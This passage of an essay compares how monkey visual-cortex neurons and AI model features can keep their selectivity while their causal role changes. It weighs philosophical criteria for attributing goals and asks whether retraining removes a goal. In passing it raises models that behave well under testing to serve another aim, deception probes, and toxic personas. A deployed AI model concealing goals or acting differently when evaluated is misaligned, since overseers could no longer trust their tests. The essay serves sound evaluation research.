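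7. **Decide in advance how large a difference counts.** Selectivity can count as unchanged only if the data rule out a change larger than a stated margin, since a small experiment may simply fail to detect one. The same holds for the causal effect. A second training run from the same starting point, with a different random seed, shows how much both measures vary between runs. The result is a divergence if one measure changes by more than its margin and the data confine the other within its own.

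## Changed use of unchanged neurons in monkey visual cortex

In 2008, Chowdhury and DeAngelis reported in the journal *Neuron* that training a monkey could remove a brain area's role in a task without changing how the area's neurons responded. They studied the middle temporal area (MT), a part of the visual cortex where most neurons fire more for motion in one direction than in the opposite one. MT neurons also carry information about depth.

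Researchers measure the selectivity of MT neurons by recording their firing while a monkey looks at different patterns. They can measure the neurons' causal effect by reversible inactivation, which means silencing a small region and testing what the monkey then does worse. The usual drug is muscimol, which acts like the brain's inhibitory transmitter GABA. Its effect wears off, so researchers can repeat the test in the same monkey after further training.

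Silencing is roughly the counterpart of ablation in a language model, and electrical stimulation is the counterpart of steering. *Linking Neuronal Direction Selectivity to Perceptual Decisions About Visual Motion* (Pasternak and Tadin, 2020) reviews an experiment in which monkeys compared the direction of two patterns of dots. When the researchers stimulated MT during the first pattern, the monkeys reported that the pattern moved in the stimulated neurons' preferred direction, even if its dots were still.

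### Losing a role in judging depth

Chowdhury and DeAngelis used two depth tasks, described in a commentary on the experiment, *Structure and Function Come Unglued in the Visual Cortex* (Wallisch and Movshon, 2008). In the coarse task, most of the dots formed a drifting cloud that extended in front of and behind the point where the monkey was looking. The other dots formed a flat surface either well in front of that point or well behind it, and the monkey had to report which. Adding dots to the cloud made the task harder.

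In the fine task, which had no cloud, the monkey saw a disc of moving dots inside a ring of still ones and reported whether the disc was nearer or farther than the ring. The researchers made this task harder by reducing the difference in depth between the two.

Monkeys that had learned only the coarse task did worse at it when the researchers silenced MT with muscimol. After the same animals learned the fine task, silencing MT impaired neither task, although recordings showed that learning the fine task had not altered the responses of MT neurons.

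An earlier study had found that monkeys could do the fine task without MT, which isn't very surprising, because neurons in many visual areas respond to depth. Unexpectedly, learning the fine task also changed which brain areas the monkeys needed for the coarse one.

Chowdhury and DeAngelis explain this as a change in decoding. In their account, MT was unreliable for the fine task, so the circuits that turn visual signals into a decision came to rely on a better source. That source also worked for the coarse task, so the monkeys no longer needed MT when they returned to it. Wallisch and Movshon suggest that the new source might be V4 or the inferior temporal cortex, visual areas that respond to the depth of one surface relative to another and contain far more neurons than MT.

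A small example shows how this could happen without any change in MT. Let m be the signal from MT and q the signal from the other area, each +1 for a near surface and −1 for a far one. The monkey reports "near" if D is positive, "far" if D is negative, and guesses if D is zero. After coarse training, suppose that

D = m,

and after fine training,

D = q.

Silencing MT sets m to 0. The monkey then has to guess in the first case but still answers correctly in the second, although m and q respond to each surface exactly as they did before.

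MT's original role in the coarse task may have come from training. The monkeys had learned to judge motion before or alongside depth, and judging motion engages MT. Wallisch and Movshon suggest that the brain may have applied the decoding it had already learned to the depth task, which also used random dots. If the monkeys had first learned to distinguish textures instead, MT might never have become necessary for judging depth.

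### Gaining a role in judging motion

Training can also make MT necessary. In *The Contribution of Area MT to Visual Motion Perception Depends on Training*, Liu and Pack (2017) trained monkeys to report the direction of a drifting grating (a striped pattern). At that stage, silencing MT had little effect on their performance. After the monkeys also learned to report the direction of noisy dot patterns, silencing MT severely impaired their judgements of both dots and gratings.

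Laamerad, Liu and Pack (2023), in *Decision-related activity and movement selection in primate visual cortex*, describe the design in more detail and reanalyse the data. Two monkeys each trained on gratings for three to four weeks, then on dots for another three to four weeks. Each pattern appeared for 67 milliseconds in the recorded neurons' receptive fields, the part of the visual field to which they responded. After a delay, the monkey reported the direction it had seen by looking at one of two targets. At the end of each phase, the researchers recorded from MT and silenced it, and after dots training they tested the monkeys on gratings again.

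After training on dots, the monkeys judged gratings as well as they had before, and the researchers detected no change in how sensitive MT neurons were to gratings. Measuring only the animals' performance and the neurons' tuning would therefore not have shown that MT had become necessary for judging gratings.

Liu and Pack conclude that training changes whether motion is read out from MT or from lower-level visual areas. This is plausible given how these areas respond to motion. Neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, respond to motion within small patches. This can be enough to tell which way a grating drifts, and Pasternak and Tadin report that monkeys with MT and a neighbouring area destroyed could still distinguish opposite directions of a grating at almost normal contrast. In a noisy dot pattern, individual dots move in different directions, so finding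 the overall direction requires combining signals over a larger region. MT neurons have larger receptive fields, and their responses increase as more of the dots move together. A monkey that learns the dot task would therefore benefit from relying on MT, and can then use it for gratings too.

All the animals learned gratings before dots, so longer practice alone might have made MT necessary. To check this, the researchers trained one monkey for another 120 sessions on gratings alone. Silencing MT after dots training had biased the animal's eye movements away from the silenced neurons' receptive fields. After the additional grating training, this bias was no longer statistically different from zero. Laamerad and colleagues say the effect on discrimination also depended on the kind of training, not its length. The change in bias is strong evidence against an effect of practice time alone, but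 it comes from a single animal.

*Increase in MST activity correlates with visual motion learning* describes a similar result in people. Experimenters used magnetic pulses to disrupt two motion areas, V3A and the human counterpart of MT with its neighbours. Before training, disrupting V3A impaired judgements of dots that all moved together, while disrupting the MT region impaired judgements of noisy dots. After people had trained on dots that all moved together, disrupting V3A impaired both kinds of judgement, and disrupting the MT region no longer had an effect.

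In the depth, grating and human experiments, people or animals learned a new task and then used the brain area suited to it for a related task as well. In the depth and human experiments, training without noise removed the need for MT even when noise was present. In Liu and Pack's experiment, training with noise made MT necessary even for a pattern without noise.

McGill University, where Liu and Pack worked, announced that MT can be either critical for visual perception or "not important at all", depending on training. This is a stronger claim than the paper's, which is only that inactivation can have "little detectable influence". A monkey that performs well without MT could still use it when it is working normally.

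### What did change in the neurons

MT's response to gratings stayed about the same, but the 2023 reanalysis shows that its activity changed in another way. A neuron's firing and the monkey's answers both vary when the same pattern is shown many times. Choice probability measures how well an ideal observer could predict the answer from the neuron's firing alone. At 0.5, the firing gives no information about the choice. Above 0.5, the neuron tends to fire more when the monkey chooses the neuron's preferred direction, and below 0.5, when it chooses the opposite direction.

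For gratings, the average choice probability was 0.511 before dots training and 0.513 after it. But Laamerad and colleagues then divided the recording sites by the eye movement that the neurons' preferred motion called for. They call a neuron congruent if the correct response to its preferred motion is to look towards its receptive field, and incongruent if the correct response is to look away. For example, if the receptive field lies to the right of where the monkey is looking, a neuron that prefers rightward motion is congruent, because the correct response to that motion is to look right, and a neuron that prefers leftward motion is incongruent.

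| Choice probability for gratings | Before dots training | After dots training |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent sites | 0.513 | 0.550 |
| Incongruent sites | 0.512 | 0.487 |

After dots training, both groups fired more when the monkey was about to look towards their receptive fields, whichever direction of motion they preferred. This did not show in the overall average because the two groups had changed in opposite ways. The congruent neurons' firing also became more variable from trial to trial, and more of that variation was shared between them.

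MT neurons therefore kept their measured sensitivity to motion while their activity came to carry information about the coming eye movement. Laamerad and colleagues think the new signal probably comes from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements and has indirect connections with MT in both directions. If selectivity means the average response to each visual pattern, the experiment still shows that the neurons' use changed without a change in their selectivity, but it does not show that everything about their activity stayed the same.

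The new signal came with a new effect on the monkeys' eye movements. After dots training, silencing MT with muscimol made the monkeys look away from the affected receptive fields more often. Injecting gabazine, a drug that blocks GABA and raises firing, made them look towards those fields more often. These opposite effects are good evidence that MT activity influenced the choice of eye movement. But the researchers report the gabazine result only for dots after dots training, so only the muscimol result shows that this influence was new.

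The reanalysis also weakens one of the original arguments about readout. In 2017, Liu and Pack reported that after dots training the neurons' choice probabilities were more closely correlated with their sensitivity to motion, as expected if the monkeys had begun to rely on the most informative neurons. Laamerad and colleagues found no significant change in this correlation in either the congruent or the incongruent group. This doesn't refute the original finding, because changes are harder to detect in smaller groups. But the inactivation results are stronger evidence that MT's role changed.

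Training sometimes does change visual neurons' tuning. The review *How perceptual learning rewires brain connectivity* describes monkeys that learned to distinguish orientations. V4 neurons with receptive fields at the trained location responded more strongly and had narrower tuning than those with receptive fields on the untrained side. The review also lists MT among the areas where studies have found altered responses after training.

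### Whether other areas only compensate

An injection might lose its effect because earlier injections had damaged the tissue or because the drug had stopped working properly. Both explanations are hard to reconcile with the two sets of results together. In the depth experiment, silencing MT had an effect before the second round of training but not after it, and in the motion experiment the order was reversed. Laamerad and colleagues also report controls showing that muscimol silenced the neurons equally well in both phases and that its effect stayed near the injection site.

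A more serious possibility is that other areas compensate while MT is silent. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues observed this within single sessions in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*. They made MT neurons sensitive to light and used a weak laser to suppress small clusters of them on a random half of trials while two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. They measured the resulting bias as the extra motion strength in the neurons' preferred direction needed to cancel it.

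The effect was 3.5 percentage points of coherence (the share of dots moving together) in the first 500 trials of the longer sessions. In later trials it was 0.7 points, which was not statistically different from zero, even though the laser reduced the neurons' firing by 40 per cent, compared with 28 per cent earlier. The effect also nearly vanished on trials where the dots and the laser lasted longer than about 350 milliseconds, even early in a session. Fetsch and colleagues suggest that the decision circuits treat the suppressed signals as unreliable and use signals from other neurons in MT or from other areas instead. They advise caution in interpreting experiments where silencing an area has no effect.

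Monkeys can also compensate for permanent damage. MT lesions at first make them much worse at judging motion, but Pasternak and Tadin report that the monkeys often recover partly or completely with further training. Some difficulty with noisy patterns can persist. Other areas can evidently supply much of the missing information; in humans, at least 17 brain areas respond to moving patterns.

Compensation alone can't explain the training results, because it wasn't enough to prevent a deficit before the monkeys learned the fine depth task or after they learned the dot task. In Liu and Pack's experiments, muscimol affected behaviour most about 18 hours after the injection, which left far more time to compensate than a laser session did. But muscimol silenced about two millimetres of cortex, while the laser reached at most half a millimetre, so muscimol left fewer unaffected MT neurons to take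 over.

Training could, however, have made compensation easier. In the depth example, suppose that fine training added the second area without removing the first, so that

D = m + q.

Silencing MT leaves D = q, and the monkey still answers correctly. With noisy signals, losing one of two sources should reduce accuracy slightly, but the loss would be easy to miss. The depth experiment therefore shows that MT was no longer necessary for the coarse task, but the decision circuits may still have been using it.

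Stimulating MT could distinguish these cases. Suppose the surface is far, so m and q are both −1, and stimulation adds 3 to m. If D = m + q, D becomes 2 − 1 = 1 and the monkey reports "near". If D = q, D stays at −1 and the monkey still reports "far". Electrical stimulation of MT can influence coarse depth judgements, so researchers could compare its effect before and after fine training. The brain may also compensate less for stimulation than for silencing. In one of Fetsch and colleagues' monkeys, earlier stimulation of MT and a neighbouring area had biased choices steadily throughout a session.

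There is already some evidence of this kind for motion. An earlier version of the paper, Liu and Pack (2016), reports that stimulating MT either biased the perceived direction of motion or only added noise, depending on training. If MT had only gained or lost a substitute, stimulation should have biased perception in both cases. The result therefore favours a change in how the decision circuits use MT's signals. MT still influenced those circuits when stimulation caused no bias, because it added noise to the monkeys' judgements.

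### Comparison with language models

These experiments measured both selectivity and causal effect in the same animals before and after training. The two-checkpoint test for language models requires both measurements at each checkpoint, but few studies of those models have made them. The neuroscientists had much less control over the network than language model researchers have. Laamerad and colleagues recorded responses to gratings at 75 sites before training on dots and 81 after it, but they didn't follow the same neurons throughout. Muscimol silenced all the neurons it reached, not just those with one preferred direction. Nobody could inspect every connection from MT to the decision circuits, or return a monkey's brain to its earlier state and train it again on a different task.

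## Which criterion should govern claims about goals

Two researchers can agree on every measurement of a feature before and after training and still disagree about whether the model has kept a goal. One may define a goal as a state that tracks what the model is trying to achieve, and the other as a state that drives its behaviour. Philosophers have debated the same choice for people and animals. Some theories require both properties, linked by learning, and others deny that a goal is any single inner state.

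### A coin detector before and after retraining

An invented example shows how these views differ. An agent plays a video game in which every level has a fork. Both branches lead to the exit, but only one has a coin. At the fork, the agent looks down each branch in turn. One feature in its network, the coin detector, has an average activation of 4.0 when the agent is looking at a coin and 0.1 when it isn't.

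The agent's developers first reward it for collecting coins, then retrain it on another task. The detector's activations stay exactly the same but its effect disappears, which can happen in two ways. The table shows how many coins the agent collects in 100 levels.

| | Detector intact | Detector ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 90 | 50 |
| After retraining: rerouted agent | 90 | 89 |
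| After retraining: indifferent agent | 50 | 50 |

An agent that picked branches at random would collect about 50 coins. Ablating the detector therefore reduces coin collection before retraining but not after, whether retraining produces the rerouted agent or the indifferent one. But the rerouted agent still goes for coins, using another part of its network, while the indifferent agent no longer favours the branch with the coin.

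### Goals as states that track something

The argument for selectivity begins with the fact that an agent can't pursue coins unless it can tell them from other things. A state that is reliably active when a coin is present carries information about coins, and a state that carries information about something represents it. The feature that tracks coins is therefore the agent's concept of its goal, and if the feature still tracks coins after retraining, the agent still has the goal.

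*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that if representing something means carrying information about it, then a successful probe is direct evidence of representation, and nothing special prevents language models from representing the world.

On this view, both retrained agents still have the goal of collecting coins. That is hard to accept for the indifferent agent, which does no better than chance. The last step of the argument is mistaken, because how well an agent recognises something doesn't show what it wants to do with it. A thief and a guard can recognise a safe equally well, though only the thief wants to rob it.

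Tracking also has trouble explaining error. Suppose the detector fires at a yellow lamp. If the detector represents whatever activates it, then it represents both coins and yellow lamps, so we can't call this a mistake, even though we would like to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that philosophers often regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representation. The philosopher Fred Dretske used a strict notion of information, on which a state can't carry the information that a coin is present unless one is. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that a looser notion could leave room for error.

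Someone who defends selectivity can make the weaker claim that the detector is the agent's concept of a coin. The agent would need this concept to pursue coins but could also have it without pursuing them. This position is sensible, but it gives up the claim that the goal survived. The weaker claim can still matter to a developer, since an agent that already recognises coins may need little further training to pursue them again.

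### Goals as states that move behaviour

*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) opens with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A grocery list can be an inventory of what someone has bought or a shopping list of what to buy. When the list and the contents of the bag don't match, the error is in the list if it is an inventory, but in the bag if it is a shopping list. Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. A belief, like an inventory, should fit the world, whereas a desire, like a shopping list, is satisfied when the world comes to fit it.

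One argument for using causal effect as the criterion is that goals belong with desires, whose function is to change the world. A state is therefore a goal because of what it makes the system do, regardless of which inputs activate it. By this criterion, the coin detector was a goal state before retraining but not afterwards, in both versions of the agent.

Direction of fit also shows why selectivity is odd evidence for a goal. People often want something most when it is absent, so there is no reason to expect a state that represents wanting coins to be active only when a coin is in view. A detector that is active when a coin is present behaves more like a belief that a coin is there.

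But a causal effect alone isn't enough to show that an agent has a goal. Suppose the agent has another feature whose activation never exceeds 0.1 in ordinary play. When researchers set it to 8, the agent heads for gems, which it normally ignores, in 70 levels out of 100. By that criterion, the agent would have had the goal of collecting gems all along. The toxic persona feature in GPT-4o is a real example. Few people would conclude from steering with it that the original model was pursuing a villain's aims.

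In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, the philosopher Zina Ward (2026; not the Ward of the backtracking paper) raises a related problem for theories of directive states, which shape what a system does. She calls a state that reliably brings about a specific behaviour a trigger. The heart's contractions distribute oxygen without representing a command to distribute it, and a motor neuron makes a muscle contract without representing a command to contract.

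Zina Ward proposes that a directive state is a representation only if it can help to bring about an outcome through different behaviours. In the coin game, researchers could test this by boosting the detector in levels where the coin is behind a wall, on a ledge, or in the other branch. If the agent reaches the coin each time, using whatever moves the level requires, the detector directs it towards coins. If the agent turns right in every level, the detector only triggers right turns.

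The refusal direction in Zhao and colleagues' experiment looks like a trigger in this sense, because it made the model call a dangerous request harmless. A goal of withholding dangerous help would not have had that effect.

Someone who defends causal effect as the criterion can accept the test with varied routes and add that only effects at ordinary activations count, which rules out the gem feature. But researchers have to measure a feature's selectivity to know which activations are ordinary, so the revised criterion depends on selectivity as well as effect.

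The rerouted agent raises the opposite problem. Its detector has no effect on coin collection, yet the agent collects as many coins as before. If ablating the detector changes nothing, that shows the agent doesn't need this feature, not that it has stopped pursuing coins.

### Learning that joins tracking to control

Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) connects the two properties through learning. Ludwig's *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993) summarises and then criticises this account. A state indicates a condition if, given certain fixed background conditions, the state's presence guarantees that the condition holds. Learning may then give the state control over some output because of what it indicates. Dretske calls this recruitment, and it gives the state the function of indicating the condition. Because the state can fail to perform this function, it can now be wrong, which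 bare tracking doesn't allow.

Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. When a fall in temperature makes a thermostat switch on the heater, the fall is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever made the thermostat switch on the heater and not the washing machine, in this case the person who wired it. Dretske's *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* applies the distinction to a computer, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

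In the coin game, the sight of a coin triggers the agent's turn. The structuring cause is the early training, when approaching whatever activated the detector brought a reward because the detector indicated coins. Before retraining, the detector meets Dretske's conditions. Afterwards it still indicates coins but no longer controls which branch the agent takes. Ludwig takes Dretske's account to require that the state still causes some movement, so the retrained detector would qualify only if it caused some other movement.

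In Dretske's account, the coin detector is a belief, while the desire for coins is the tendency for a connection to form between an indicator and a movement when that movement leads to coins. This complicates using the account as a theory of goals. In an artificial agent, the reward and the weight-update rule produce that tendency during training, so a checkpoint with fixed weights may not have it. The account explains well how the detector came to affect behavior, but it leaves unclear where a trained network's goal would be.

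Millikan's theory is more useful here because it focuses on the systems that use a signal. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* describes the underlying scheme, in which a sender and receiver evolve together, and a sign represents something only in relation to the sender that produces it and the receiver that uses it. For Millikan, a representation is directive when its function is to guide the mechanisms that use it towards bringing about what it represents.

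Millikan's example is a hen calling its chicks to food. The call directs the chicks to come and eat, and it also describes where food is, since it works properly only if there is food. It leads straight to action, without the chicks first forming a belief about food, combining it with a desire and drawing a conclusion. Millikan names such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, and thinks they are more primitive than pure beliefs or pure desires.

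Before retraining, the coin detector resembles the hen's call because it both indicates that a coin is down this branch and directs the agent there. Retraining removes the directive role. The descriptive role may remain, as long as some other part of the network still uses the signal. On this reading, a change in a feature's effect can change what the feature means, even though it responds to exactly the same levels.

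Millikan's notion of function allows another reading. A thing's function is, roughly, what things of its type have been doing that explains why they keep being reproduced. A thing can have a function that it seldom performs. The eyeblink reflex, for example, usually goes off without keeping anything out of the eye. Perhaps the retrained detector still has the function of steering the agent towards coins but fails at it, much as a stopped heart is still an organ for pumping blood. Or perhaps retraining is a new round of selection that cancels the old function. No measurement on the checkpoint could decide between these readings, because they differ only in how much weight they give to its history.

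Ludwig has three objections to Dretske, all of which also apply to networks. One is that a belief doesn't always cause the same behaviour. A person who feels insulted may shout, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want, so it is hard to see which behaviour the belief was recruited to cause. Another is that a state acquires its function only once it controls the output, so the function can't explain how the state came to control the output. The earlier fact that the state indicated something explains that.

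Ludwig also imagines a person who has existed for only five minutes. We would explain this person's actions by their reasons, although they have no history of learning. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce the coin agent's weights, the agent would behave exactly like the trained one, but on Dretske's account none of its states would represent coins.

For comparing checkpoints, though, one can keep the useful part of the theory and leave out the history. If the detector controls behaviour because of what it indicates, experiments should show that removing what it indicates damages the behaviour in a matching way, and that correcting a false indication repairs it.

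### Harding's tests of information, use and misrepresentation

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns these ideas into three criteria for deciding when the activations at some point in a language model represent a property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular.

The activations carry *information* about the property if a probe can predict the property from them on new inputs. The model *uses* that information if removing it makes the output worse in an expected way. *Misrepresentation* must also be possible. An activation misrepresents the property if moving the activation towards the correct value improves the output in an expected way.

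Removing information is harder than it sounds, because nobody knows how the later layers decode the activations. Harding's solution is to use many probes as stand-ins for the later layers. An intervention a on the activation h counts as removing information only if

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

for every successful probe g that is a plausible stand-in, where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the probe's prediction. The intervention must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties about the same. Harding treats this as an ideal that real experiments approach to different degrees.

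Damage from ablating a feature is evidence that the model was using it only if the errors reflect the information removed. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent after "the man with the children". If ablating the subject's grammatical number brings both to 50 per cent, that is evidence that the model was using the number. If the model instead switches to "was", its answer may be just as wrong, but the error is unrelated to number because "was" is also singular.

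Before retraining, ablating the detector in the coin game reduces coin collection to chance. If the agent still reaches the exit as often as before, this is the expected kind of damage. The agent also missed ten coins with the detector intact. Suppose that in six of those levels the detector fired at a yellow lamp in the empty branch, and that when researchers lower its activation at the lamp to 0.1, the agent takes the coin in five of the six. In that case, the detector was misrepresenting the lamp as a coin. After retraining, the detector still passes the test of information but fails the test of use.

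Strictly, the retrained agent's coin detector fails Harding's criteria only for the task of collecting coins, because the criteria apply to one task at a time. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to learn what a network represents overall, but the restriction is useful for comparing checkpoints. The retrained agent might use the same detector to answer a question about whether a level contains a coin, and a researcher could easily mistake that use for evidence that the agent still pursues coins.

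*Representation in large language models* also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its purposes. Neither paper requires it for something to count as a representation. But correcting an error is among the most direct tests of whether a feature controls behaviour because of what it tracks.

A feature can pass all three tests without carrying a goal. An agent that learned to avoid coins might collect only 10 coins in 100 levels, but 50 when its coin detector is ablated. The detector carries information about coins, the agent uses that information, and errors in the detector lead to matching errors in behaviour. Harding's criteria concern properties of inputs, so they weren't meant to distinguish seeking from avoiding. A claim that a feature carries the goal of collecting coins also needs evidence that boosting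 the feature within its normal range brings the agent to coins, by different routes in different levels.

### Goals as patterns in the whole system's behaviour

On the remaining view, no feature is the goal. Its best-known defender, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, held that we attribute beliefs and desires to a system because doing so predicts and explains what it does. If that is what justifies claims about goals, they describe the behaviour of the whole system rather than a particular inner state, since many different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour.

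*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines a similar formal measure, which MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this measure, a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it is optimising for that outcome. Random choices score lowest, and always choosing the best action scores highest.

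At a fork with two branches, the calculation is short. Let p be the share of levels in which the agent takes the coin, with p at least one half. The best prediction from the hypothesis of a somewhat unreliable coin-seeker improves on random guessing by

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits per choice. This is 0.53 for the original agent and for the rerouted agent, which both have p = 0.9, and 0 for the indifferent agent. On the whole-system view, then, the rerouted agent has kept its goal and the indifferent agent has lost it, whatever the detector does.

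| Criterion | Rerouted agent still has the goal? | Indifferent agent still has the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| The detector tracks coins | Yes | Yes |
| The detector affects coin collection | No | No |
| The detector tracks coins and controls behaviour because of it | No | No |
| The agent's behaviour as a whole | Yes | No |

Only the whole-system criterion gives the answer most people would give in both cases. The other three do worse because they apply to a single feature, while the question is about the agent. They work better for the narrower question of whether that feature carries the goal.

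The whole-system view also has several problems, which Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate with a mouse that may or may not want cheese. If the maze has no cheese, every path is equally good, and nobody can distinguish a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering about. Behaviour also doesn't show how specific the goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They conclude that goal-directedness isn't an objective property of a system and that a measure of it shows only how well a certain kind of model fits.

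That conclusion weakens claims about a single model more than it weakens comparisons between checkpoints. If researchers use the same definition of the goal and the same set of levels for every checkpoint, a fall from 0.53 bits to 0 is a real change in the agent, even if another definition would have given different numbers.

A more serious difficulty is that different goals can produce the same behaviour in every test. If the branch with the coin always has brighter light, an agent that seeks light will look like one that seeks coins. A model might also behave well during a test because doing so serves some other aim. More tests can help, for instance with the light and the coin in different branches, but there are too many possible situations to test them all, and someone has to think of the right one. Looking inside the network could also help, by showing that the feature controlling the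 turn responds to light.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a network's goals can be found by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that goals have no unique form inside a network. But a network made only of linear layers computes a single linear map, which is the product of its weight matrices. Tasks with different solutions should usually give different maps, so the difference between the tasks was probably present in the weights, in a form that these probes couldn't detect. Two checkpoints of one model are also easier to compare than separately trained networks.

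### Reading a goal from a language model's activations

Evidence about a model's goals can conflict, as a study of a real model shows. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square on grids written out as text. They trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. A nonlinear probe correctly identified roughly 70 per cent of squares, and the goal position it predicted was on average less than two steps from the true one, even on the largest grids.

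They then checked whether the model's moves were optimal on the map that the probe had decoded. On average, 82.5 per cent were. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures come from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This is a good idea for separating ability from aim, but the results don't yet show that it works. Averaged over grid sizes, 86.9 per cent of moves were optimal on the true grid, so the true grid accounted for the model's behaviour better than the decoded map did. On an open grid, two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so even a badly wrong map would make some mistakes look sensible. A baseline using a map decoded from a different grid of the same size would show how many. The team's remedy is to let the probe output several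 candidate positions for the agent and the goal. This raises the share of moves that count as optimal, but it would do so for almost any map.

The causal evidence is weaker still. The team took activations from a grid with the agent or the goal elsewhere and patched them into a single layer, at the template tokens where the probes had worked. This didn't change the model's choice of move. The choice changed only when they patched all the layers at once, and then only at the grid tokens or the last token before the move. They don't settle whether the link is causal. Like the coin detector after retraining, the decoded goal location is clearly selective but so far has no demonstrated effect, though a single-layer patch might fail just because other layers still supply the original location.

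The model's behaviour also showed that, on grids with a key but no door, it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs without being asked to. Three-quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text to connect keys with progress in games. Whether this is a small goal of its own or a habit that interferes with the goal in the prompt depends on how the model would behave if picking up keys were penalised or keys were harder to reach.

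### The documented cases

The earlier experiments mostly concern habits and dispositions rather than goals in a rich sense, but the same criteria apply. The direction that triggers backtracking only after reasoning training looks like an old state if judged by what activates it and a new one if judged by its effect. It looks newly recruited on Dretske's account, although nobody has established what it indicates.

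If a fine-tuned model still represents requests as harmful but no longer refuses them, that representation has lost much of its effect on behaviour. We would conclude that the model has the same goal as before only if we judged goals solely by selectivity, that is, by what activates a feature.

If effect is the criterion, the toxicity neurons that stopped firing in GPT-2 still count as states that promote toxic text, even though the model as a whole has become much less toxic.

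The toxic persona feature could already produce villainous behaviour before fine-tuning, but the original model did not regularly behave that way, so there was no such pattern for the feature to explain. After fine-tuning on bad advice, the feature is more active on ordinary questions. A follower of Dretske would have to decide whether it now misrepresents those questions or has come to represent something else.

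Like the rerouted agent, monkeys that no longer needed visual area MT to judge depth kept doing the task using other neurons.

### What each claim about a model needs

Different claims about goals need different criteria. The claim that a model pursues a goal should be judged by the whole system's behaviour. The claim that a particular feature carries the goal needs evidence of selectivity, of causal effect, and of a connection between them. Selectivity alone is enough only for claims about what information a model has.

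| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| "A probe from the old checkpoint still works" | The unchanged probe, with its old threshold, classifies new examples correctly in the later checkpoint | A new probe trained on the later checkpoint |
| "The model represents X" | Activations track X on reworded and unfamiliar inputs, and correcting them corrects the model's mistakes about X | A probe that may be reading vocabulary |
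| "This feature drives the model towards X" | Ablating it on ordinary inputs reduces pursuit of X, and boosting it within its normal range leads to X by different routes | Steering at a strength the feature never reaches by itself |
| "The model pursues X" | The model's choices favour X when the route, the cost and the surroundings change | A feature that responds to X |
| "Training removed the goal X" | Pursuit of X stops even in situations that used to provoke it, and no other mechanism has taken over | A feature that has fallen silent or lost its effect |

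People often move from the claim in one row of this table to the claim in the next without noticing. When an old probe works on the new checkpoint, they say that the model still represents deception, and soon that it still intends to deceive. Each further claim needs an additional experiment. The second row also sets a stricter standard for "represents" than many researchers do, since they apply the word to any information that a probe can read. That usage is harmless as long as nobody draws conclusions about behaviour from it.

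The claim in the last row is the hardest to support because it asserts an absence. The indifferent agent collects coins at chance rate in the tested levels, but it may still pursue them in a level that resembles its original training, or after a few rounds of new training. If it does, whether it had lost the goal or only stopped acting on it partly depends on how "losing a goal" is defined. A developer deciding whether to release the agent can avoid this question by separately reporting how the agent behaves now, which conditions bring the old behaviour back, and how much retraining that takes.
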